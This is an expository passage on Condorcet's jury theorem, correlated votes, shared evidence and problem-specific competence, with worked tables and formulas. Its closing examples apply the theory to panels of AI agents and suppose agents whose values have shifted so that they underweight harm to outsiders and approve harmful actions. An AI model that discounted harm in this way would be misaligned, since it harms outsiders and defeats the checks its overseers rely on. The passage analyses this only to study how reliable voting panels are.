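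Suppose 80 percent of defendants with such a purchase are guilty, and each juror, knowing only of the purchase, votes "guilty" with probability 0.9. Given the purchase, the jurors' votes are independent, but whether those votes are correct is not. Each juror is right in 74 percent of these cases, and two jurors are both right in 65 percent, compared with the 55 percent expected if one being right were independent of the other being right. The correlation between the two being right is 0.53. Learning that one juror was right does not help predict the next juror's vote, but it is strong evidence that the defendant is guilty, and therefore that the next juror will be correct in voting "guilty", as jurors usually do.

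A jury theorem is about whether the majority is correct, so one must hold the correct answer fixed as well as the common causes. Given that the defendant is guilty, a juror is right exactly when they vote "guilty", so if the jurors vote independently, they are also right or wrong independently. In the cyanide case, each juror is then right with probability 0.9 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 if not, independently of the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the correct answer together with all common causes the decision problem. Problem-conditional independence is their term for independence given the decision problem. When the correct answer is already one of the common causes, as in the weather example, this is the same as independence given the common causes alone.

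The simplest form of Condorcet's theorem instead assumes that the correctness events are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that this assumption lacks a convincing causal justification. A causal graph supports claims about how people vote, but whether they vote correctly also depends on what the correct answer is.

### Which causal structures guarantee which condition

Holding more facts fixed does not always make votes more independent. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, an intelligence agency knows that two suspects will meet if and only if both leave home at noon. Two observers, who cannot communicate, each watch a different suspect and predict a meeting if that suspect leaves at noon. If the suspects decide separately, the predictions have no common cause and are unconditionally independent.

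Once the correct answer is fixed, the two observers' predictions become dependent. If no meeting takes place but the first observer predicted one, the first suspect must have left home, so the second must have stayed in and the second observer must have predicted no meeting. This happens because the correct answer is a joint effect of what the two observers saw, and fixing a joint effect creates a dependence between its causes. If each suspect leaves half the time, each observer is right with probability 3/4. Both are right with probability 1/2, less than the 9/16 that independent correctness events would give, so the correlation between these events is negative, at −1/3. The same applies to two AI agents that each review one half of a program and vote on whether the whole program works.

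Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem covers all these cases. It assumes that no vote causes another and that each variable, given its direct causes in the graph, is independent of everything it does not affect. Under these assumptions, common-cause-conditional independence always holds. Problem-conditional independence also holds, unless the correct answer is a joint effect of different voters' votes or of private causes of their votes. A corollary gives the much stricter requirements for the remaining two conditions.

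| Independence | What one holds fixed | Causal structure that guarantees it | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Nothing | The votes have no common causes | Competent jurors judging the same defendant |
| State-conditional | The correct answer | The correct answer is the only common cause | Sunshine in the courtroom |
| Common-cause-conditional | All common causes | Any, if no vote causes another | A juror who copies a neighbour's vote |
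| Problem-conditional | The correct answer and all common causes | The correct answer is not a joint effect of different votes or their private causes | The two suspects |

The exception for joint effects also covers self-fulfilling votes, as when predictions of a bank run cause one. Jury theorems exclude that case anyway, because they assume that the vote does not determine which answer is correct.

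The assumption that no vote causes another allows voters to talk beforehand, because what they say is another common cause of the votes they then cast separately. AI agents can therefore read each other's proposals before voting simultaneously, but the assumption fails if they vote in turn and see earlier votes.

State-conditional independence requires that two votes share no influence except the correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that this condition has little real-world significance. Their own jury theorem assumes problem-conditional independence instead and has a less optimistic conclusion than Condorcet's.

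### When all jurors see the same evidence

Shared evidence alone is enough to change Condorcet's conclusion. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a trial as a chain in which the crime leaves evidence and the evidence influences every vote. The jurors have no other access to the truth. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent defendant's hair to the crime scene. An onlooker who knows the defendant is innocent and sees ten jurors vote "guilty" will infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way. State-conditional independence therefore fails, although the votes are independent given the evidence.

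Dietrich and List compare each juror with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. They assume that each juror is more likely than not to vote as this observer would, whatever the evidence. That probability may be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The probability that the majority is correct therefore approaches the probability that the evidence would lead an ideal observer to the truth.

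In the simplest case, jurors agree with the ideal observer with the same probability *a* whatever the evidence is, and the evidence points to the truth with probability *q* for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Let *P<sub>n</sub>* be the majority accuracy that Condorcet's formula gives for *n* independent voters of competence *a*. Then

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = q\,P_n + (1-q)(1-P_n)$$

The first term covers good evidence that the majority reads well, and the second covers misleading evidence that the majority luckily misreads. As *n* grows, *P<sub>n</sub>* approaches 1 and the sum approaches *q*. With *a* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9, a single juror is right 74 percent of the time, and the majority compares with that of independent jurors of equal competence as follows:

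| Jurors | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Independent | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.96 | above 0.9999 |

The difference hardly matters for three jurors. New jurors who share the evidence add almost nothing once the jury has more than eleven members, because they improve the jury's reading of the evidence but not the evidence.

This ceiling remains even when the correlation is low. If the evidence is so confusing that *a* is only 0.55, but *q* is still 0.9, the correlation between two jurors' correctness is below 0.004. Detecting it in a single pair would take nearly 300,000 cases, yet a very large jury would still be wrong in one case out of ten. Dietrich and List contrast their result with earlier models, such as those with opinion leaders, in which a group's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as its votes are not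 too highly correlated.

The ceiling also limits what a verdict can prove. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial. Three independent jurors, each right 80 percent of the time, would raise the probability of guilt to 98 percent by unanimously voting "guilty". If the jurors share evidence that is misleading in one case out of ten, no number of unanimous votes can raise it above 90 percent. A court that required 95 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt could then never convict on the vote alone. In a very large jury, an 80 percent majority is as strong a sign of guilt as a unanimous vote, because either result shows only which way the shared evidence points.

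The argument does not require the crime to have caused the evidence. Dietrich and List mention a gun that the defendant bought two days before the crime, much like the cyanide purchase. Their theorems still apply as long as the truth is related to the votes only through the evidence.

Their assumption about how jurors read evidence is more vulnerable. Jurors may share a prejudice, such as taking nervousness for guilt, that makes most of them misread the same testimony. The majority then converges to the misreading, and its accuracy can fall short of the ceiling. This is clearest in mathematics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, logical facts settle whether a conjecture is true, so an ideal reasoner can always reach the truth. But a large group of mathematicians can be wrong, for instance because they all find the same flawed argument convincing.

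### Private evidence

Outside a courtroom, voters can often look for their own evidence. Dietrich and List acknowledge that Condorcet's conclusion could hold if each juror saw the crime scene from a different angle and so had separate evidence. They set this possibility aside for trials because the law requires jurors to use only what is presented in court. Noticing different parts of the same testimony does not give jurors separate evidence, since the testimony as a whole still limits what the jury can know.

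The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unlimited private evidence as perhaps the only case in which a large group approaches certainty. In its example, several doctors each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Every test must be more likely to be right than wrong, whether or not the virus is present, and the results must be independent given the truth. The doctors must not exchange information, and each new doctor must have a new test to run. State-conditional independence then holds, and so does Condorcet's theorem. But if something in the patient's physiology distorted every test in the same way, the doctors' votes would again have a common cause. Experiments can sometimes come close to these conditions, but most political questions cannot, because the relevant facts are limited and everyone draws on the same ones.

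However, Condorcet's conclusion can hold even when voters sometimes rely on a shared source. The paper *The wisdom of stalemates* uses a model in which each voter follows either a private source or one that everybody shares. If the private source is right with probability *s*, the chance of following it must exceed 1/(2*s*) for the conclusion to hold, which is 0.714 for *s* = 0.7. This is the opinion-leader threshold in another form.

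Below the threshold, adding voters can make a majority less accurate. Suppose each voter follows a private source with probability 0.6 and a shared source otherwise. The private sources are each right 70 percent of the time, and the shared source 60 percent. One voter is then right 66 percent of the time and a majority of seven about 72 percent, but the majority of a very large group only 60 percent. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of animal groups, explains that adding members at first averages out individual errors, but the shared source increasingly determines the decision.

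Private evidence must also support the correct answer. Suppose the agents voting on whether to delete a backup folder stop relying on one shared inventory, and each checks a different, randomly chosen file for a copy elsewhere. If one file in a thousand has no other copy, deleting the folder is unsafe, but almost every agent will find a duplicate and vote "safe". Although the agents check separately, nearly all of their evidence is misleading, so a majority will approve the deletion.

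## What large majorities converge to when voters share causes

Votes become independent once one holds all their common causes fixed, but applying Condorcet's theorem to each fixed case does not establish that large groups are almost infallible. Dietrich (2008) explains why in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. Voters may be right more often than wrong over a broad class of cases and still be likely to go wrong in a single case with its particular evidence.

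### One assumption at a time

Dietrich objects to measuring voters' competence over many cases but their independence within one, writing that "one cannot have it both ways." For example, judges on a criminal court seem both competent and independent. Each judge is right in most cases, because misleading evidence is the exception. Within any one case, once the testimony, the deliberation and the room temperature are fixed, nothing remains that could link one judge's vote to another's.

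In a single fixed case, independence is a safe assumption, but nobody can tell whether the competence assumption holds. Suppose the evidence points so strongly to guilt that each judge votes "guilty" with probability 0.95. Each judge's competence is then 0.95 if the defendant is guilty, and 0.05 if the defendant is innocent and confessed in court to protect the real murderer. To know which value applies, an observer would already have to know whether the defendant is guilty, and so would not need the judges.

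If the case is instead drawn at random from the court's whole docket, the competence assumption becomes plausible. But the independence assumption fails, because some cases come with misleading evidence that makes many judges err together. Dietrich considers this failure worse in one respect, because we know that the independence assumption is false here, whereas in a fixed case we don't know whether the competence assumption is true.

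Holding only some of the common causes fixed does not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assuming independence is justified only when many facts are held fixed, and assuming competence only when few are, so the two assumptions are almost never justified together. They conflict in realistic decisions but are logically compatible, so there can be exceptions, such as doctors who can run an unlimited number of separate tests. In other cases, a jury theorem has to allow problem-specific competence to fall below one half on some problems.

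### Easy and hard problems

The simplest theorem of this kind is in *Independent Opinions?* by Dietrich and Spiekermann. Votes are independent given the decision problem. Every voter has the same competence *p*, above one half, on every easy problem, and competence 1 − *p* on every hard one. The majority's accuracy then follows Dietrich and List's formula for jurors with the same evidence, with the share of easy problems, *e*, in place of the probability that the evidence points to the truth:

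$$P(\text{majority correct}) = e\,P_n + (1-e)(1-P_n) = (1-e) + (2e-1)\,P_n$$

Only *P<sub>n</sub>*, the accuracy of a majority of *n* independent voters of competence *p*, depends on the number of voters, and it rises towards 1. The majority's accuracy therefore converges to *e*, the share of easy problems. It rises on the way there if easy problems are the commoner kind, falls if hard ones are, and stays at exactly one half if the two are equally common. With *p* = 0.6:

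| Share of easy problems | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.3 |

The limit does not depend on *p*. In the top row, if competence were 0.9 on easy problems (instead of 0.6) and 0.1 on hard ones, three voters would be right 78 percent of the time, but no number of voters would exceed 80 percent.

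Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that easy problems are more common than hard ones with an argument from stability. A voter who was wrong on most yes-or-no questions would eventually notice, and could then do better by reversing every opinion. This works only for voters who find out the correct answers, so the argument seems strong for weather forecasters, who find out the next day, but weak for jurors, who may never learn whether the defendant was guilty.

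The theorem also depends on the symmetry between *p* and 1 − *p*. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that if competence on hard problems is below one half but not equal to 1 − *p*, larger groups can be less accurate even when most problems are easy.

### When competence is more often high than low

*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012; journal version 2013) proves a more general theorem that allows any number of competence levels. It replaces Condorcet's competence assumption with one that Dietrich and Spiekermann later named tendency to competence. This assumption requires problem-specific competence to be the same for all voters, and to lie any given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below. For example, competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49.

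If votes are also independent given the problem, the majority's accuracy never falls as the group grows through the odd numbers, and it converges to

$$P(\text{easy}) + \tfrac12\,P(\text{neutral})$$

On a neutral problem, competence is exactly one half, so a majority vote in a group of any odd size is right half the time. If 60 percent of problems are easy, 20 percent neutral and 20 percent hard, a group's accuracy approaches 70 percent as the group grows. It would approach 100 percent only if every problem were easy.

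The proof pairs each level of competence with its mirror image. Let $B_n(p)$ be the accuracy of a majority of *n* voters on a problem where their competence is *p*. Reversing every vote turns competence *p* into 1 − *p* and a correct majority into an incorrect one, so $B_n(1-p) = 1 - B_n(p)$. Averaging over all problems and collecting each pair of levels gives

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = P(\text{hard}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{neutral}) + \sum_{p>1/2} B_n(p)\,\big[P(p) - P(1-p)\big]$$

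Here *P*(*p*) is the probability of a problem on which competence is *p*. Only $B_n(p)$ depends on the group's size, and it rises with each added pair of voters, as in Condorcet's theorem. Tendency to competence means no square bracket is negative, so the sum cannot fall as pairs are added. As *n* grows, every $B_n(p)$ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the total of the brackets, which is *P*(easy) − *P*(hard). Adding the terms in front of the sum gives the limit.

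In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, competence is 1, 0.8 or 0.6 with probabilities 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and 0, 0.2 or 0.4 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. One voter is right 57 percent of the time, a majority vote among eleven is right 61 percent of the time, and a majority vote in a very large group is right 65 percent of the time. The gain from voting is modest, and a group of one hundred already gets nearly all of it.

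The last steps of the proof show that the limit does not depend on tendency to competence. That assumption only guarantees that accuracy never falls as the group grows, and it is stricter than this requires. Suppose competence is 0.6 on 70 percent of problems and 0.3 on the rest. The assumption fails because 0.3 is more common than its mirror image, 0.7, which never occurs. Yet accuracy rises at every step as the group grows, from 0.51 for one voter towards 0.7.

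Problems that everyone is certain to get right, or certain to get wrong, don't affect whether accuracy rises as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore show that the requirement need not hold at competence levels of 0 and 1. Evidence that misleads every voter lowers the accuracy that large majorities converge to, but it would also mislead a single voter, so it is no reason to prefer a smaller group.

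### Ninety-nine percent and forty-nine percent

Tendency to competence refines the idea that voters are usually right, and an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann shows why the refinement matters. A government asks its economic advisers yes-or-no questions. Half are easy, and each adviser answers them correctly with probability 0.99. On the other half, which might include whether the 2008 banking crisis would bring a major recession, the probability is 0.49. Each adviser is right 74 percent of the time overall. Under mild conditions, each is also right more than half the time whichever answer is correct, which satisfies the classical competence assumption.

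A very large panel of these advisers is nevertheless right only half the time. Its majority is almost always correct on the easy questions. On the others, the share of correct votes in such a large panel stays close to 49 percent, so the majority is almost always wrong.

| Advisers | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority correct | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.736 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

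The premise of tendency to competence fails because a competence of 0.49 has probability one half, while its mirror image, 0.51, has probability zero. The advisers' high competence on the easy questions cannot make up for this, since the premise depends on how often each level occurs compared with its own mirror image.

Shteingart and colleagues' formula shows which problems cause the losses. On problems with competence *p*, adding two voters to a group of 2*m* + 1 changes its accuracy by an amount proportional to (2*p* − 1)[*p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>*m*+1</sup>. When competence is 0.99, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01, and its powers quickly approach zero. Three voters already get 99.97 percent of these easy questions right, so more voters can add almost nothing. When competence is 0.49, *p*(1 − *p*) is almost 0.25, its maximum, and each new pair lowers accuracy slightly, even after thousands of pairs.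 In a large group, nearly all further change in accuracy comes from problems on which competence is close to one half.

The decline is slow, so the example is a weaker argument against small panels than it may seem. A panel of eleven is less accurate than a single adviser by under half a percentage point. But the decline can occur even when hard questions are rare. If nine in ten questions were easy, one adviser would be right 94 percent of the time, three advisers 94.8 percent, and a huge panel 90 percent.

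Tendency to competence is difficult to check in real voters because it cannot be inferred from an average score. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply in their handbook chapter that we need to know only that certain inequalities hold, not anyone's exact competence. That is true, but the adviser example depends on the difference between 0.51 and 0.49, and telling those two levels apart would take thousands of votes on a single question.

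The assumption does better against an objection from the philosopher David Estlund, called the disjunction problem. For example, a town might have to choose between a two-lane road bridge with plants and no street lights, and any other bridge. When such a specific option is best, voters will seldom recognise it, so their competence may then be far below one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that this threatens only theorems that require competence whichever option is correct. Suppose the specific option is best 5 percent of the time, and voters are right with probability 0.1 when it is and 0.9 when it is not. Tendency to competence holds easily, and a large electorate is right 95 percent of the time, although it almost never chooses the specific option when it should.

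### Deliberation and education

In the classical framework, discussion before a vote has an uncertain effect because it may make voters more competent but less independent. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that discussion leaves independence intact, since being persuaded by someone's argument is different from copying their vote. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, his claim holds for independence given the problem but not for classical independence. If the arguments voters have heard are counted as part of the problem, the remaining question is whether hearing them makes voters more likely to be right.

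For a very large group, a change in competence on a problem matters only when it crosses one half. Education that raises competence from 0.55 to 0.65 helps a committee of eleven a great deal but hardly helps an electorate of millions, which was already almost certain to be right. Raising competence from 0.45 to 0.55 turns the electorate's decision from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right, and a persuasive mistake that lowers competence from 0.55 to 0.45 does the opposite. Dietrich and Spiekermann stress the benefits of education, which they conclude can raise the upper limit on a group's accuracy. Their theorem gives equal reason to worry about misinformation, which can lower that limit.

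### Exchangeable voters and de Finetti's theorem

So far the common causes have been ones we could in principle list, such as testimony or a discussion. The same mathematics applies when nobody can list them, provided the voters are exchangeable. Voters are exchangeable when the probability of any pattern of correct and incorrect votes depends only on how many votes are correct, not on which voters cast them.

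The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an endless sequence of exchangeable voters behaves like independent voters with a shared random competence. It is as if chance first selected a number ρ between 0 and 1, and each voter were then right with probability ρ, independently of the others. Peleg and Zamir write the theorem as

$$P(k \text{ of } n \text{ correct}) = \binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 \rho^k(1-\rho)^{n-k}\,dF(\rho)$$

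where *F* is the probability distribution of ρ. They suggest thinking of ρ as the effect of the public information about a defendant, which is the same for every juror. They also prove that a large group approaches certainty exactly when ρ is above one half with probability 1.

Ladha brought this theorem to the study of juries in 1993. He concluded that a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter if ρ always exceeds one half, or if its average exceeds one half and its distribution is either symmetric with a single peak or a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that ρ tends to exceed one half in all three cases, so their own theorem covers them and adds that accuracy rises each time the group grows. They also correct a small error in Ladha's result, which fails when ρ is always 1 because a majority then can't be more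 accurate than a single voter.

Pólya's urn is an instance of Ladha's third case. Each vote appears to influence later ones, yet the votes are exchangeable. The share of "right" balls converges to ρ, which has a beta distribution.

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the share of correct votes converges to ρ as the group grows. Anyone with a thousand voters' answers to many questions with known solutions can therefore estimate the distribution of ρ by plotting how often 50 percent of the voters were right, how often 60 percent were, and so on.

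De Finetti's theorem requires an endless sequence of exchangeable voters, so it applies to a panel only if one could keep adding voters of the same kind. In such a sequence, the covariance between two voters' correctness equals the variance of their shared random competence ρ, which cannot be negative. Three agents that sometimes err, but never two at once, can be exchangeable, but their correctness is negatively correlated, so no shared random competence could produce their votes.

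Dietrich interprets exchangeability as describing an observer's ignorance. A planner who knows nothing that distinguishes the voters should give the same probability to every reordering of them, even if some are experts and others are not. ρ then describes the planner's uncertainty, and the limit is how confident the planner can be in a huge majority. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most people are mistaken about a question of this kind should be at most 80 percent confident in the result, however many people vote.

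### Equal correlations, unequal limits

De Finetti's theorem also shows exactly what a correlation coefficient leaves out. For exchangeable voters with average competence *u*, the pairwise correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\rho)}{u(1-u)}$$

Average competence and correlation therefore fix only the mean and variance of ρ. The accuracy of a large majority depends on how often ρ exceeds one half, which the mean and variance do not determine.

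Suppose the competence of one group is 0.8 on half of all problems and 0.4 on the other half. In another group it is 0.7 on 80 percent of problems and 0.2 on the remaining 20 percent. Both groups have an average competence of 0.6. In both, the variance of ρ is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.04/0.24, or 1/6. Ladha's bound and the effective number of votes are the same for the two groups at every size. Their majorities nevertheless behave quite differently:

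| Problem-specific competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.4, equally often | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 (80 percent) or 0.2 (20 percent) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The group in the top row has many hard problems, on which each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The other group has fewer hard problems, but its voters do very badly on them. These two patterns lower a single voter's accuracy equally. For a majority vote in a large group, voter accuracy slightly below one half is as bad as accuracy far below it, so only the number of hard problems matters.

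In a more extreme example, competence is 1 on some problems and 0.51 on the rest, in proportions that make the average 0.6. The correlation is then 0.15, and the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. If competence on the harder problems is 0.49 instead, and the proportions are adjusted to keep the average at 0.6, the correlation rises only to 0.18, but the limit of the majority's accuracy falls from 1 to 0.22. With 101 voters, the majority is still right 66 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second, because it takes thousands of votes for competence so close to one half to have its full effect.

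Testing voters in pairs cannot reveal such differences, because in both groups in the table any two voters are both right on exactly 40 percent of questions. With three voters, the majorities differ by 2.4 percentage points, and it would take about 1,500 questions to identify the group. With eleven voters, the difference is 12 points, and it would take about 60. Testing a fairly large panel is therefore better for anyone who plans to rely on a large one.

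### Voters of unequal competence

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorems require all voters to be equally competent on each problem. Critics can fairly object that real groups are not like this, and the theorems depend heavily on the assumption. Without it, new members may be less competent than existing ones and make the majority less likely to be right.

One reply is that large groups need only be competent on average. Dietrich proves that on a fixed problem, with independent votes, the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent if average competence settles at a level above one half, even if many members are below one half. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for accuracy to approach 100 percent when independent voters differ in competence. As Peleg and Zamir state the result, average competence may fall towards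 one half, as long as its excess over one half, multiplied by √*n*, grows without limit. This is because the expected lead of the correct side must outgrow the chance variation in the vote, which is proportional to √*n*. If 101 voters have an average competence of 0.6, and the excess halves each time the group quadruples, the majority's accuracy stays near 98 percent.

When voters share causes, one can apply this reply to each problem separately. If no problems are neutral, the group's accuracy converges, as the group grows, to the share of problems on which average competence is above one half. But the reply does not restore the conclusion that each enlargement of the group improves its accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann remark that one might complain that the reply rescues the wrong conclusion, because they find the infallibility of large groups less believable than the benefit of enlarging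 them.

Another reply is to form larger groups by drawing a fresh group of the desired size at random from a fixed pool, instead of adding new members to old ones. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter, Berend and Sapir proved in 2005 that larger groups are then more reliable if everyone in the pool is right more often than not. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) relatedly compares a majority with one of its members picked at random. In a pool with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a randomly chosen member is right 70 percent of the time, and the majority of all three is right 79 percent of the time.

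The majority is still worse than the best member, so this reply depends on whether anyone can identify that member. Estlund argues that nobody can do so beyond reasonable doubt in politics, so citizens may reject rule by supposed experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any available proxy, such as a university degree, may be misleading. This seems persuasive for electorates but is much less persuasive where voters have long records on similar questions, because one can then consult the voter with the best record or give that voter's vote more weight.

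The theorem requires voters to be equally competent on every problem, which excludes one valuable kind of diversity. According to the encyclopedia, equal competence is compatible with diversity because voters can be equally reliable for different reasons, such as using different information. That is correct about their overall records, but voters with equal records can still differ in competence on particular problems. Suppose there are two equally common types of problem and two schools of thought. Members of one school have competence 0.9 on the first type and 0.3 on the second, and members of the other have the reverse. Everyone is right 60 percent of the time. A large group from a single school is right on only half of all problems. A large group drawn equally from both schools has an average competence of 0.6 on every problem and is almost always right.

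## Voters who are more likely wrong than right

A group drawn from two schools of thought does well because each school makes up for the other's weaknesses. Mixing schools doesn't help if all the available voters lean towards the same wrong answer. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace warned in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that each voter in an assembly may be more likely wrong than right, because the assembly is poorly informed or because the truth contradicts established prejudices. The majority is then probably wrong, and adding voters makes an error more likely.

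### Condorcet's theorem in reverse

The proof about tendency to competence relied on a mirror rule for $B_n(p)$, the accuracy of a majority of *n* independent voters with competence *p*. For odd *n*,

$$B_n(1-p) = 1 - B_n(p)$$

Majorities of independent voters with competence 0.45 are wrong exactly as often as majorities of the same number of voters with competence 0.55 are right. A single voter with competence 0.45 is right 45 percent of the time. The majority is right 42.5 percent of the time with three such voters, 37 percent with eleven, about 16 percent with 101 and less than 0.1 percent with 1,001.

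Voters can do systematically worse than chance if they all rely on the same misleading sources. Goodin and Estlund (2004) call this a "common mode failure" in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*. Their example is the US Senate, which passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution on the war in Vietnam with about 98 percent of the votes cast. They find it incredible that senators had a competence of 0.98 on any such subject, and just as incredible that they had one of 0.02. They think the most plausible explanation is that the senators all relied on President Johnson's fabrications. Mere ignorance does not explain competence below one half, since someone who knows nothing can toss a coin. Such low competence is thus a sign of misinformation, or of a rule of thumb that misleads in the case at hand.

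In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) asks how likely Condorcet's conclusion is to hold when nobody knows how competent the voters are. Suppose each voter's competence is drawn independently at random, with a mean of one half. The probability that the majority approaches certainty of being right as the group grows is then zero, because good and bad voters nearly cancel out, leaving average competence too close to one half. If the mean is below one half, the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

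That result depends heavily on setting each voter's competence separately. Suppose instead that all voters share one unknown competence, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The majority vote of a very large group is then equally likely to be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on whether the shared competence is above or below one half. This seems closer to the situation of voters who share causes, since the main uncertainty about them is which side of one half their competence is on.

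### Correlation slows the harm

Correlation makes a majority vote more accurate when voters' competence is below one half, as with the urn that starts with mostly "wrong" balls. At competence 0.45, a majority of perfect copies is right 45 percent of the time at every group size, while the accuracy of a majority of independent voters falls from 45 percent towards zero as the group grows.

In an intermediate case, every voter repeats the same source on a fraction *r* of questions and judges independently on the rest. The source is right 45 percent of the time, and so is each voter when judging independently. The correlation between any two voters is then *r*, and the majority's accuracy is a weighted average, 0.45*r* + (1 − *r*)$B_n(0.45)$.

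| Correlation | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0007 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Other patterns of dependence protect a large group much more. Suppose each voter copies an opinion leader one time in five, and the leader is also right 45 percent of the time. The correlation is only 0.04, yet a majority of 1,001 is right about 45 percent of the time. When the leader is right, each voter's chance of being right rises to 0.56, so the majority is almost certainly right. Copying helps because a group that leans wrong needs luck to decide correctly, and it spreads the leader's lucky judgement to many voters.

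This complicates the advice to make a panel's members less alike. Suppose a company replaces eleven identical agents, which are right 45 percent of the time on a type of question, with eleven independent ones. If the new agents are no more competent, the panel's accuracy drops from 45 to 37 percent. To match the identical agents, each new agent would have to be right about 48 percent of the time, or about 49.4 percent in a panel of 101. Greater independence helps once competence is above one half, so the company needs to know whether its agents are right more than half the time before diversifying the panel.

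### Better on average, worse on hard questions

Few voters are wrong about most things, so a more realistic danger is a group that is good overall but bad at one kind of question. Suppose agents voting on whether to delete folders have competence 0.7 on four fifths of questions and 0.3 on the rest, which might involve folders that look like duplicates but hold the only copy of something. On any given question, the agents vote independently.

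| | 1 agent | 3 agents | 11 agents | 101 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 | near 1 | 1 |
| Hard questions | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | near 0 | 0 |
| All questions | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is an instance of Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem on easy and hard problems. Someone who looked only at that row would conclude that voting works well, because eleven agents make a third fewer mistakes than one agent, and a very large panel makes about half as many as one agent.

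Voting removes most of the scattered errors on easy questions but adds to the systematic errors on hard ones. A single agent errs on 38 percent of questions, with 24 points from easy questions and 14 from hard ones. A panel of eleven errs on about 25 percent, with 6 points from easy questions and 18 from hard ones. A single agent would stop three in ten of the bad deletions, while the panel stops fewer than one in ten.

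Whether voting is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. By the mirror rule, voting raises accuracy on an easy question by exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on a hard one, and easy questions are four times as common. So if a mistake on a hard question does more than four times as much harm as a mistake on an easy one, a single agent does less expected harm than a majority of any size. That ratio is plausible in the example, because keeping a redundant folder uses some disk space, while deleting the only copy of a customer's records could do far more harm.

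### Shared shift and independent noise

A simple model shows why voting removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose each agent forms a numerical judgement before voting. Agent *i*'s judgement is

$$x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where θ is the true value, *b* is a shift that all the agents share, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's own noise, which averages zero and is independent of the other agents' noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* judgements has a mean squared error of

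$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. With a shift of 10 and noise of 10, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 14.1 for one agent, 10.4 for eleven and 10.05 for 101. The first ten extra agents remove most of the error that averaging can remove, and the next ninety remove little more.

Agents whose values have shifted are an example. Suppose a company scores the harm of each proposed action from 0 to 100 and wants its agents to block anything above 50. The agents have come to care less than the company does about harm to outsiders, so on average they score each action 10 points too low. They may foresee exactly what an action would do and still give the consequences too little weight, so showing them more evidence would not help.

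An agent votes to block an action when its own score is above 50. With an odd number of agents, the majority blocks the action exactly when the median score is above 50, so the vote reduces noise much as averaging does. With a shift of 10 and noise that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, the agents vote correctly with these probabilities:

| True harm | Correct vote | 1 agent | 11 agents | 101 agents |
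|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | allow | 0.93 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 55 | block | 0.31 | 0.09 | near 0 |
| 65 | block | 0.69 | 0.91 | near 1 |

The shift makes votes on the mildest action more accurate, since agents without it would allow that action only 69 percent of the time. When the true harm is between 50 and 60, however, the shift moves the average score across the limit. Competence then falls below one half, and a large panel almost always approves the action. The panel behaves like a single agent with no noise and a limit of 60, so it applies the wrong limit more consistently than any of its members does.

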